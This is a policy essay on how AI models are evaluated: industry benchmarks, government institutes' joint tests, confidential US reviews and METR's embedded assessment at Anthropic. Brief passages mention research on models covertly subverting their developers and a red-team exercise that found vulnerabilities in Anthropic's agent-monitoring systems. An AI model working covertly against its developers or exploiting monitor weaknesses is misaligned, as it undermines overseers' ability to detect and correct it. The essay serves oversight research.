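MLCommons is partly a platform and partly a governance body. Its software for running the tests is public, and a company can apply to have its own system tested. It also writes the standard that defines a violation, and says it wants that standard to become the basis of an international one. In most industries, separate organisations do these jobs. ISO, for example, writes standards but leaves testing and certification to others. Doing both lets MLCommons quickly correct a definition that annotators find confusing. But it also means that MLCommons, which wants its test to be widely used, decides how demanding the test is.

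According to MLCommons (2025), the service added French in February 2025 and a trial version in Chinese, released with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, that June. Chinese and Hindi were still in development a year later. By May 2026 the AILuminate benchmarks had 59,624 prompts and had covered 109 models. MLCommons also has groups working on tests for agents, images and financial services.

The AI Verify Foundation belongs to Singapore's media and technology regulator, so the partnership gives AILuminate a link to government. According to the foundation's *Collaboration with MLCommons*, it signed an agreement with MLCommons in May 2024 and has offered an early version of the benchmark through its testing software, Moonshot. Marketech APAC reports that Singapore has since proposed a global standard for benchmarking and red-teaming AI.

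The AILuminate Global Assurance Program is the closest thing to certification. MLCommons (2026) announced it in February with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The programme is meant to connect general standards with evidence of how a system performs, but the announcement was only a commitment to build it, so it is too early to judge. If it leads to certificates, the conflict of interest will matter more, because Google and Microsoft would be backing a scheme that could certify their own products.

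### The 2023 proposal for an international consortium

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed a consortium of developers and outside evaluators to deal with much larger risks, those to whole nations or to systems such as finance and global supply chains. Its partial list of outside evaluators of such risks, from September 2023, has six names and gives the partners of only two.

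They thought this young field was badly organised. Evaluators concentrated on the most extreme risks and neglected others, and knowledge did not spread easily between organisations. Competition could also lower standards, for instance if evaluators were lenient to win work from developers.

Part of the argument for a consortium is that it reduces the number of relationships needed. If 5 developers, 6 evaluators and 4 regulators each deal directly with every member of the other two groups, they need 5 × 6 + 5 × 4 + 6 × 4 = 74 relationships. If they each deal only with a consortium, they need 15. This makes coordination easier, but a captured or badly run consortium would affect everyone.

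The consortium would have decided which evaluations mattered most, assigned them to evaluators, accredited those evaluators and protected their independence. It would also have coordinated the response to worrying results and helped manage companies' "responsible scaling policies", which are promises to add safeguards as models become more capable.

Several of these functions now exist in separate places. AILuminate has the mixed membership and the shared standard, though it deals with everyday chatbot hazards. Government institutes test models jointly, and Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore announces new AI safety initiatives* describes one such exercise in ten languages. California has legislated for state approval of evaluators. Nothing has clearly replaced the coordinated response. A membership body would find this the hardest part to carry out, because members would have to accept delays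 to their own products based on someone else's test. Rivals that agreed to hold back releases might also breach competition law.

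## Government institutes: international joint tests and confidential US reviews

A developer can leave a consortium if it dislikes a decision, but it cannot escape a government as easily. Governments also don't need a developer's money, and their staff can hold the security clearances that some tests of hacking or weapons knowledge require. However, a government institute usually cannot expand as quickly as a private firm, and it answers to politicians who may want their country's AI companies to beat foreign rivals. It is therefore important to decide which tests a government should run itself.

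### When officials should do the testing

*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, looks for guidance in nine existing systems of outside checks, mostly American. They include aircraft certification, approval of medical software, audits of company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear power plants. Officials do much of the work in some of these systems. At nuclear plants, for example, they collect evidence alongside the operator's staff and then judge it themselves. Private parties carry out most of the steps for radio devices, because the devices are too numerous and varied for officials to test them all, and a faulty one does relatively little harm.

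Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into a three-step procedure:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. It is more critical if the possible harm is severe or poorly understood, if the company's claims are hard to verify, or if the auditor will see sensitive information. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could acquire them. Private firms have an advantage when there are many audits and little sensitive information.
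3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

Suppose Alder, the invented company from earlier, wants someone to test whether its new model can break into computer networks. The tester needs a version without safeguards and may discover attacks that criminals could copy, so the audit is critical. Only a few companies make such models, so a public institute could probably keep up. Alder also needs someone to run ordinary benchmarks and check its risk management procedures. Stein and colleagues would leave that work to private evaluators, whom a public body would accredit and penalise for poor work.

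They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States would need hundreds of public staff, with up to a dozen people working on a single threat. A simple calculation gives a similar order of magnitude. If an institute tests 20 models a year, each for three threats, and every test takes 12 people six weeks, it needs about 96 full-time testers. It would need more people to develop new tests and oversee private auditors. Many of the staff would have to be technical specialists, who make up over 70% of the US Food and Drug Administration's auditing teams.

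The procedure's main weakness is that it is based on how regulators divide the work now, which may not be how they should. Stein and colleagues assumed that a system is effective when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry, and did not measure whether the nine systems work well. Some of their measurements are also crude, such as using the number of Google News results to gauge public concern. But the basic reasoning is sensible, and it allows for change. In aviation and medicine, officials learned from years of access to companies' information, wrote clearer guidelines, and gradually handed more of the auditing to private firms.

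### Three joint tests by ten institutes

The international network of government institutes has published three joint tests since its launch in November 2024. They were mainly meant to improve testing methods, so they are more useful for learning how governments can work together than for judging which models are safe.

The first joint test was a pilot in which the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks. It answered questions much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The second, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and, in a larger part, languages. Singapore used its Moonshot software to give two models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. An AI model scored the answers, and people checked the scores. The third, in July 2025, tested whether agents would leak sensitive information, assist with fraud or carry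 out cyberattacks.

Adan and colleagues used the published reports to code what each member did. The table gives each institute's main recorded role in each exercise:

| Institute | Pilot | Languages and cybersecurity | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
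| United States | Led and ran models | Advised on the analysis | Did not take part |
| Japan | Not recorded | Led and ran models | Translated, labelled and analysed |
| Australia | Not recorded | Ran its own tests | Ran its own tests |
| France | Not recorded | Supplied a hacking benchmark | Built new tasks and ran its own tests |
| South Korea | Not recorded | Translated, labelled and analysed | Ran its own tests |
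| EU AI Office | Not recorded | Advised on the analysis | Ran hacking tests |
| Canada | Not recorded | Translated, labelled and analysed | Translated, labelled and analysed |
| Kenya | Not recorded | Labelled and analysed | Built new tasks, with no recorded model runs |

Institutes led all or part of an exercise eight times and ran models every time. In the 14 recorded roles where they did not lead, they ran models only five times. The first figure is not very surprising, because running the main tests is a large part of leading an exercise. The second is more informative, because it shows that ten governments' names on a report do not necessarily mean ten independent checks. In the language tests, only Singapore, Japan and Australia have a record of running the models.

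Kenya took a larger part in the design but apparently gained no more control over the testing. In the second exercise, its staff labelled answers in Kiswahili (Swahili) and wrote the analysis for that language. In the third, they also built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, adding risks that matter in Kenya to the test. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Four institutes contributed substantially to the third exercise's design without leading the exercise, and Kenya was the only one of them that ran no models.

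National wealth does not fully explain this. Canada, a rich country, also has no record of running models, and most of its work was translation, labelling and analysis. Either country may have chosen its role, since it would be wasteful for ten institutes to run the same test. The published reports do not show whether this happened, and they probably describe the leaders' work in more detail than anyone else's. The pilot report does not name the seven non-leading members, so 7 of the 29 records are blank.

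#### Unreliable scores in some languages

It matters who can rerun a test because AI scorers disagreed with human reviewers more in some languages than in others. In the second exercise, the AI scorer disagreed with them on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). In the third exercise, it ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on which AI model did the scoring, and was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most categories of risk. India, where Telugu and Hindi are spoken, is not a member of the network, and Kenya, where Kiswahili is spoken, had no control over the scoring tools.

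Errors of this size can badly distort comparisons. Suppose a scorer is wrong equally often about good and bad answers. Then

measured failure rate = error rate + true failure rate × (1 − 2 × error rate)

If a model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts in each of two languages, and the scorer's error rate is 5% in the first and 30% in the second, its measured failure rates will be 14% and 34%. The model will look more dangerous in the second language although it behaves the same in both. If another model has a true failure rate of 20% in both languages, the measured gap between the models will shrink from 10 points to 9 in the first language and to 4 in the second. The human checks in the joint tests were valuable because they let the institutes discover such problems.

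The institutes' official status helped them bring together staff who knew the languages, and it drew more attention to the results. It gave them no special access to the models in the first two exercises, because anyone with enough computing power can download and run those models. Official status also doesn't make an automatic scorer more accurate in Kiswahili. That requires a Kiswahili speaker with the authority to change the scorer and rerun the test.

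### Taking part and being in control

Adan and colleagues built a framework around this problem. It is called PAAI, after the four things it examines:

- Power covers the design authority and infrastructure authority described earlier, meaning control of the test and of the resources it runs on.
- Access covers the terms on which an evaluator can use these resources, including when the provider can withdraw them.
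- Adequacy is about whether the test is rigorous and suits the place where people will use the system.
- Independence means that the evaluator can choose what to test, publish the results and repeat the work without needing anyone's approval.

Different groups can hold the two kinds of power, which gives four possible arrangements. Adan and colleagues found three of them among the twelve African projects they studied and the fourth only in the joint tests.

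| Arrangement | Who designs the test | Who controls the resources | African projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, at least mostly | Outsiders | 4 |
| Dependent innovation | The African team | Outsiders, or the team has none | 5 |
| Constrained independence | The African team | The African team, at least partly | 3 |
| Execution without design | Others | The institute that runs the test, such as the EU AI Office in the third exercise | 0 |

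Kenya's roles in the two later joint tests both count as extractive collaboration. So does a study in which hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans, while researchers in Spain designed the method and did the analysis. That study needed only one consumer graphics card, so hardware costs did not keep the African hospitals out of the analysis.

The African research community Masakhane created the Uhura benchmark by having people translate two English tests into six African languages. Masakhane depended on OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models, which it tested through the companies' online services, partly with free credits from OpenAI. Several of the benchmark's co-authors also worked for OpenAI. The team published its results independently, but it could not see inside the models and would have had to stop if it had lost access. Another project, IrokoBench,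 relied on support from five short-term programmes.

Only two projects reached a high level of independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda studied speech recognition with a foundation grant and about 20 hours of processor time. University researchers in South Africa built a collection of more than 115,000 labelled tweets using their own computers, volunteers and some paid cloud services. Both projects were fairly cheap, so a modest budget can be enough when the team controls it. However, neither needed a frontier company's permission to test an unreleased model, and money alone may not secure that permission.

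The coding involves debatable judgements. Adan and colleagues treat a foundation grant as under the evaluator's control because the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the project, even though the money eventually runs out. Lelapa AI, which trained a small language model, and IrokoBench both relied on free computing credits, but the researchers coded Lelapa's control as partial and IrokoBench's as external. They acknowledge that independence, as they define it, is bound to depend partly on who controls the resources, because it includes the ability to run and repeat tests. Three researchers coded each case separately and then agreed on an answer, but they did not report how often they initially disagreed. They plan to interview the institutes, which would give better evidence of who had wanted which role.

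Their recommendations for joint tests are fairly modest. Each participant should get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the exercise, and have the right to publish separately and keep using the tools it helped build. This would cost more than having one institute run everything, but it would let a second institute find errors that the first missed, which is one of the main reasons to involve several governments.

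### Common methods without legal force

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has also published advice to make separate evaluations more consistent. Its July 2026 guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, explains to outside evaluators how to run a test, from choosing its purpose to fixing faults in the code. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a more detailed American guide, and uses three of its principles: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control.

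The guide is most useful where these principles conflict. It recommends scoring every model's answers by the same criteria, even when evaluators adapt the prompts to each model. It also recommends comparing automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample, which would expose the kind of error that the joint tests found. It warns that automation can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can easily score. For example, they might test recall of medical facts when the question is whether a chatbot gives good advice to a worried patient.

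The guide leaves out much of the work that governments care about most, including red-teaming, building new tests and interpreting results. It also excludes studies of whether AI helps people do something they otherwise could not, such as make a weapon. NIST proposes practices for measuring this "uplift" in a separate draft, which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

Evaluators can ignore this guidance without penalty, and no official checks whether those who claim to follow it do. Voluntary guidance can still become a practical requirement if large customers insist on it. NIST's testing centre has an agreement to support evaluation when the US government buys AI systems, which could eventually make companies take its methods more seriously. For now, the guidance mainly helps evaluators who already want to do good work.

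### Confidential reviews in the United States

A centre within NIST tests unreleased models for the US government under agreements with their developers. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the federal government had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). Most of its published assessments carry the name CAISI.

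In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, which it had renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, and experts from across the government can take part. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Stein and colleagues think public bodies should do this kind of sensitive testing. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, which few private evaluators could offer.

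#### The June executive order

President Trump set up a second route on 2 June 2026 by signing the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The order gave several departments 60 days to create a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

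The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, and then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The final order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

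The executive order does not specify what happens if the government finds something alarming. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, criticised this gap and said companies could still release powerful models without meaningful review (JURIST, *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*).

An official said on 3 August that the framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the White House went through the framework with large AI companies and some smaller ones but said it would not be published. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that people at the meeting were still discussing a possible follow-up, so the text may not have been quite final.

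Most of what outsiders know about the US framework comes from unnamed people with first-hand or second-hand knowledge of it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gives the fullest account. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. Companies are expected to submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. This makes it more likely that the government tests the version customers will get, but leaves the company little time to fix a serious problem. During the review, the model stays in a secure environment, and even the company's own employees have limited access to it. If that is right, the review would also restrict the company's internal use of the model, and many earlier proposals for regulation overlooked internal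 use.

Several officials share responsibility, and no single agency is in charge. This arrangement makes it hard to know who would answer for a mistake.

#### How voluntary the reviews are

Events in June suggested that refusing the government might have consequences. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both models off the market. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The general release came on 9 July, after officials agreed.

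*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main concern is that a president with secret standards could favour friends and punish enemies, for example by giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but it points to the administration's long legal fight with Anthropic, which gives observers a reason to ask whether the export controls were only about security.

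Analysts with different politics have reached similar conclusions. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also calls the arrangement de facto licensing. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls it soft compliance, because a company cannot really refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports her view, and also reports that five Democratic senators asked the White House for its standards and its reasons for restricting Anthropic's models.

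"Licensing" is probably too strong a word for the framework itself, because the export controls came from a separate power and two cases in one month do not establish a general rule. But the critics are right that companies now have to guess what the government will do if they decline a review. Beyer's complaint that the order is too weak is compatible with theirs, because an informal system does not require anyone to act on results that show a model is dangerous, or to justify blocking a safe one.

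#### What secrecy protects

The administration has not made its reasons for withholding the framework clear. Some secrecy is easy to defend, and the coalition of 28 organisations that asked President Trump to publish the framework accepted as much. In its letter, which ARI (2026) published on 9 September, the coalition said there might be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. The case for secrecy depends on which information the government is withholding:

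| Information | Reason to keep it secret | Cost of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and attack methods | Developers could train on them, and criminals could copy them | Outsiders cannot check the quality of the test |
| Detailed results for one model | They could show criminals what the model can do or how to defeat its safeguards | Customers do not know what problems remain |
| The exact threshold for a covered model | A developer could aim to score just below it | Smaller developers cannot tell whether the review applies to them |
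| Who decides, how long they have, and how they choose trusted partners | None that is obvious | Favouritism and mistakes are hard to detect |

The White House could publish its procedures and keep the tests classified, much as MLCommons publishes AILuminate's grading rules but keeps the prompts secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and objects to any secret rules for such an important technology.

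Smaller developers complain that their largest competitors have seen rules they haven't been shown. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The framework apparently excludes open-weight models. This spares their developers some work, but customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry US officials most, though their developers would be unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review anyway.

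The coalition includes groups that rarely agree, such as the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress. It argued that Congress needs to see the framework to write good AI laws. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wants a civilian agency to conduct the reviews so that people can see and question its work. Bills now before Congress would give the Commerce Department legal powers over frontier models.

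#### What the public has seen since

The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and there is no sign that the White House has released it since. At the end of September, six large companies signed a White House pledge that includes independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The pledge did not reveal how the government's own reviews work.

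CAISI does publish some of its work, including advice on handling incidents during training and testing, and assessments of individual models. The models it named in its 2026 assessments are mainly Chinese, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. These models are open-weight, so an outside group with enough computing power can repeat at least the parts of an assessment that use public tests.

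Such checks are worth doing because CAISI is not neutral in this competition. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists its duties, which include assessing American and foreign systems, resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation and ensuring US dominance of international standards. CAISI can still measure accurately, and its technical staff may keep politics out of the results. Readers who doubt an unfavourable finding about a Chinese model can download the model and test it, but they usually cannot find out whether CAISI has made a favourable confidential finding about an American one.

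## METR at Anthropic: outside evaluators working inside a company

Confidential government reviews let officials examine a model before release, but the public learns almost nothing from them. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for private evaluators, usually known as embedded evaluators, to work inside a company and see roughly what an employee sees. The best-documented case so far is METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, published on 5 November. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

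### The case for working inside

Apollo Research's main argument for embedding is that tests of a model's final version come too late. By then the company has finished training the model, and its staff may have been using it for weeks. METR made a similar argument in January 2025, calling pre-release testing an inadequate framework for managing AI risk.

Apollo's new project at OpenAI shows what evaluators hope to gain. It concerns "subversion", meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims:

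1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

An outsider with only the finished model could test the second claim and part of the fourth. Testing the first requires training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and testing the third requires records of what the models did inside the company.

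Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a further reason for embedding evaluators. The company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. An embedded evaluator can read this material and tell the public what it implies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that embedded evaluators can follow the decisions behind a model, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and notice blind spots. Because the public will often get an evaluator's judgement without the evidence behind it, all this helps them only if they have grounds to trust that judgement.

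Smaller exercises had already shown that such access can be useful. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. Testing a released model would not have revealed them, because they were in the company's internal safeguards.

### From pledge to report

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training process. Amodei gave METR as an example of a suitable evaluator and compared the arrangement to the supervisors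 that regulators place inside banks.

Other companies quickly expressed support. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites statements by Amodei, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | METR begins its assessment at Anthropic |
| By 12 September | Anthropic, and then OpenAI, pledge employee-like access |
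| 18 September | Anthropic announces a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture; the AI Evaluator Forum publishes its letter |
| 29 September | The White House releases its Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promise to use outside auditors or evaluators |
| 15 October | Anthropic says it has started to give METR employee-like access, and that it is also working with Accenture and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks |
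| 29 October | METR finishes its work on the assessment |
| 5 November | METR publishes the assessment |
| 16 November | OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors |

METR's assessment probably began under an earlier arrangement, since its stay lasted just over eleven weeks but ended only two weeks after Anthropic said employee-like access had started. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year, and it started this project a month before Amodei's pledge.

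Anthropic's announcement covered six METR employees, but the assessment took about 28 weeks of one person's work, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time while it lasted. The six may have worked on it part time, or some may have had other tasks. The assessment mostly shows what METR could do with the access it had before October, and the newer arrangement has not yet produced much that outsiders can judge.

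### What METR could see and publish

Anthropic itself chose METR. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. METR has other sources of money, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics, and figures on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), this was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. Midway through,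 Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject.

The stated terms of the October arrangement are more generous. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team received company equipment and workspace. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) explains that the team has roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to METR as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

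Anthropic can remove confidential information from METR's public reports, but it has described this right more narrowly than METR has. For the November assessment, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. Under the October terms, Anthropic says it can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. It cannot veto publication, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

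The assessment began in August, so it probably used the older, broader terms. The effect of the new wording is hard to predict because a category such as model architecture could cover a few technical details or much of the evidence about how a company makes progress.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR wanted to know how much AI is accelerating AI research at Anthropic. If models help build their successors, outsiders may have less time to notice and respond to a dangerous development.

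Its main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly scores had grown in two periods:

acceleration = yearly growth since October 2025 / yearly growth before then

METR's main estimate of the acceleration was 1.9, meaning that a score that used to rise by 10 points a year would now rise by 19. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

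The ratio also depends on whether progress in the earlier period was normal. If that period was unusually slow and Anthropic would typically have gained 12 points a year, 19 points would be an acceleration of only about 1.6 times. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

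METR combined this analysis with other evidence, much of it now redacted. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The Associated Press's one-sentence summary, in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), says that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. It omits the restriction to well-specified tasks, which matters because nobody knows how far gains on such tasks carry over to open-ended work.

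METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors were probably more important in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if the overall pace has doubled and AI provides 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would be improving at 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. Bot Mutiny adds that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

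Interviews and polls were less consistent. One researcher said colleagues used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the largest cause of the speedup. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this estimate little weight, though it is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. A researcher who can write an experiment in an hour may still have to wait a week for the computers to run it, and the idea may turn out to be useless.

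#### Comparing private and public statements

Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speedup of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

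Anthropic's public statement was not false, and the difference between the two versions is small. But only someone who had read both could have noticed it, and making such comparisons is one of the best uses of an embedded evaluator.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

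### The missing evidence

METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The items it could not discuss include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (better methods that get more out of the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

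Anthropic's reason for the redactions is respectable, because anyone who worries about how fast AI is progressing should not want instructions for accelerating it to become public. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so outsiders cannot tell whether safety or commercial interest motivated a particular redaction.

METR's right to disclose redactions keeps readers from mistaking an incomplete report for a complete one, but they still can't work out what the hidden evidence implies. Suppose an evaluator at Alder, the invented company from earlier, has four measures of acceleration, 1.3, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.7, which average 2.0. The average of the published figures rises to about 2.2 if Alder redacts the lowest and falls to about 1.8 if it redacts the highest. The evaluator can still report 2.0 and explain that it depends partly on a hidden number, but readers have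 to trust that the evaluator gave that number a sensible weight. METR's readers need a good deal of trust, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to combine it.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains why this is a serious loss. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, six weeks before the assessment came out. She argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too immature for evaluators just to verify companies' claims, most of which are too vague to confirm or refute. She thinks evaluators should investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy safety practices that work, outside scientists could join discussions of standards, and everyone could judge the evaluators.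 If evaluators publish only an overall verdict, a company can choose a friendly evaluator and few people will notice.

The November assessment falls well short of this ideal, largely because of decisions METR did not control. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

### Doubts about METR's independence

Gyges thinks METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. His essay appeared in mid-September, so it responds to Amodei's pledge rather than to the assessment.

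Some of Gyges's evidence comes from METR, which has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw, and Gyges thinks a similar rule would exclude METR.

Gyges also has doubts about METR's funding. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, the main product those companies sell. The foundation Coefficient Giving, whose primary funders have invested in Anthropic, paid for a programme at the RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the foundation intended the money for METR from the start, though he says he cannot prove it.

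METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor.

The point about staff numbers is a good objection to what Amodei promised, because a team of six cannot verify that thousands of people follow safety practices every day. The objection is less relevant to a narrow question such as the speed of progress, which METR could study with half a year of one person's work.

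The social ties are harder to assess from outside. METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR also criticised the wording of a public statement and raised the possibility that a threshold had been crossed. Earlier in the year, after reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version in line with an updated review. None of this looks like favouritism, but friendship could still influence less visible choices, such as which questions to pursue or how hard to argue over a redaction.

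In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR admitted that its need for good relationships with companies had affected the project's design and its decisions along the way. It had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by what it published. In November it added that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. These disclosures help readers interpret the reports, but METR still faces pressure to maintain good relationships with the companies.

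Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It also says that embedded evaluators do not reduce its own responsibility for safety. It concedes that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. These gaps weaken the comparison with banking, where supervisors have legal powers that the bank cannot withdraw. Placing government evaluators inside AI companies, as some lawmakers want, would come closer to the banking model.

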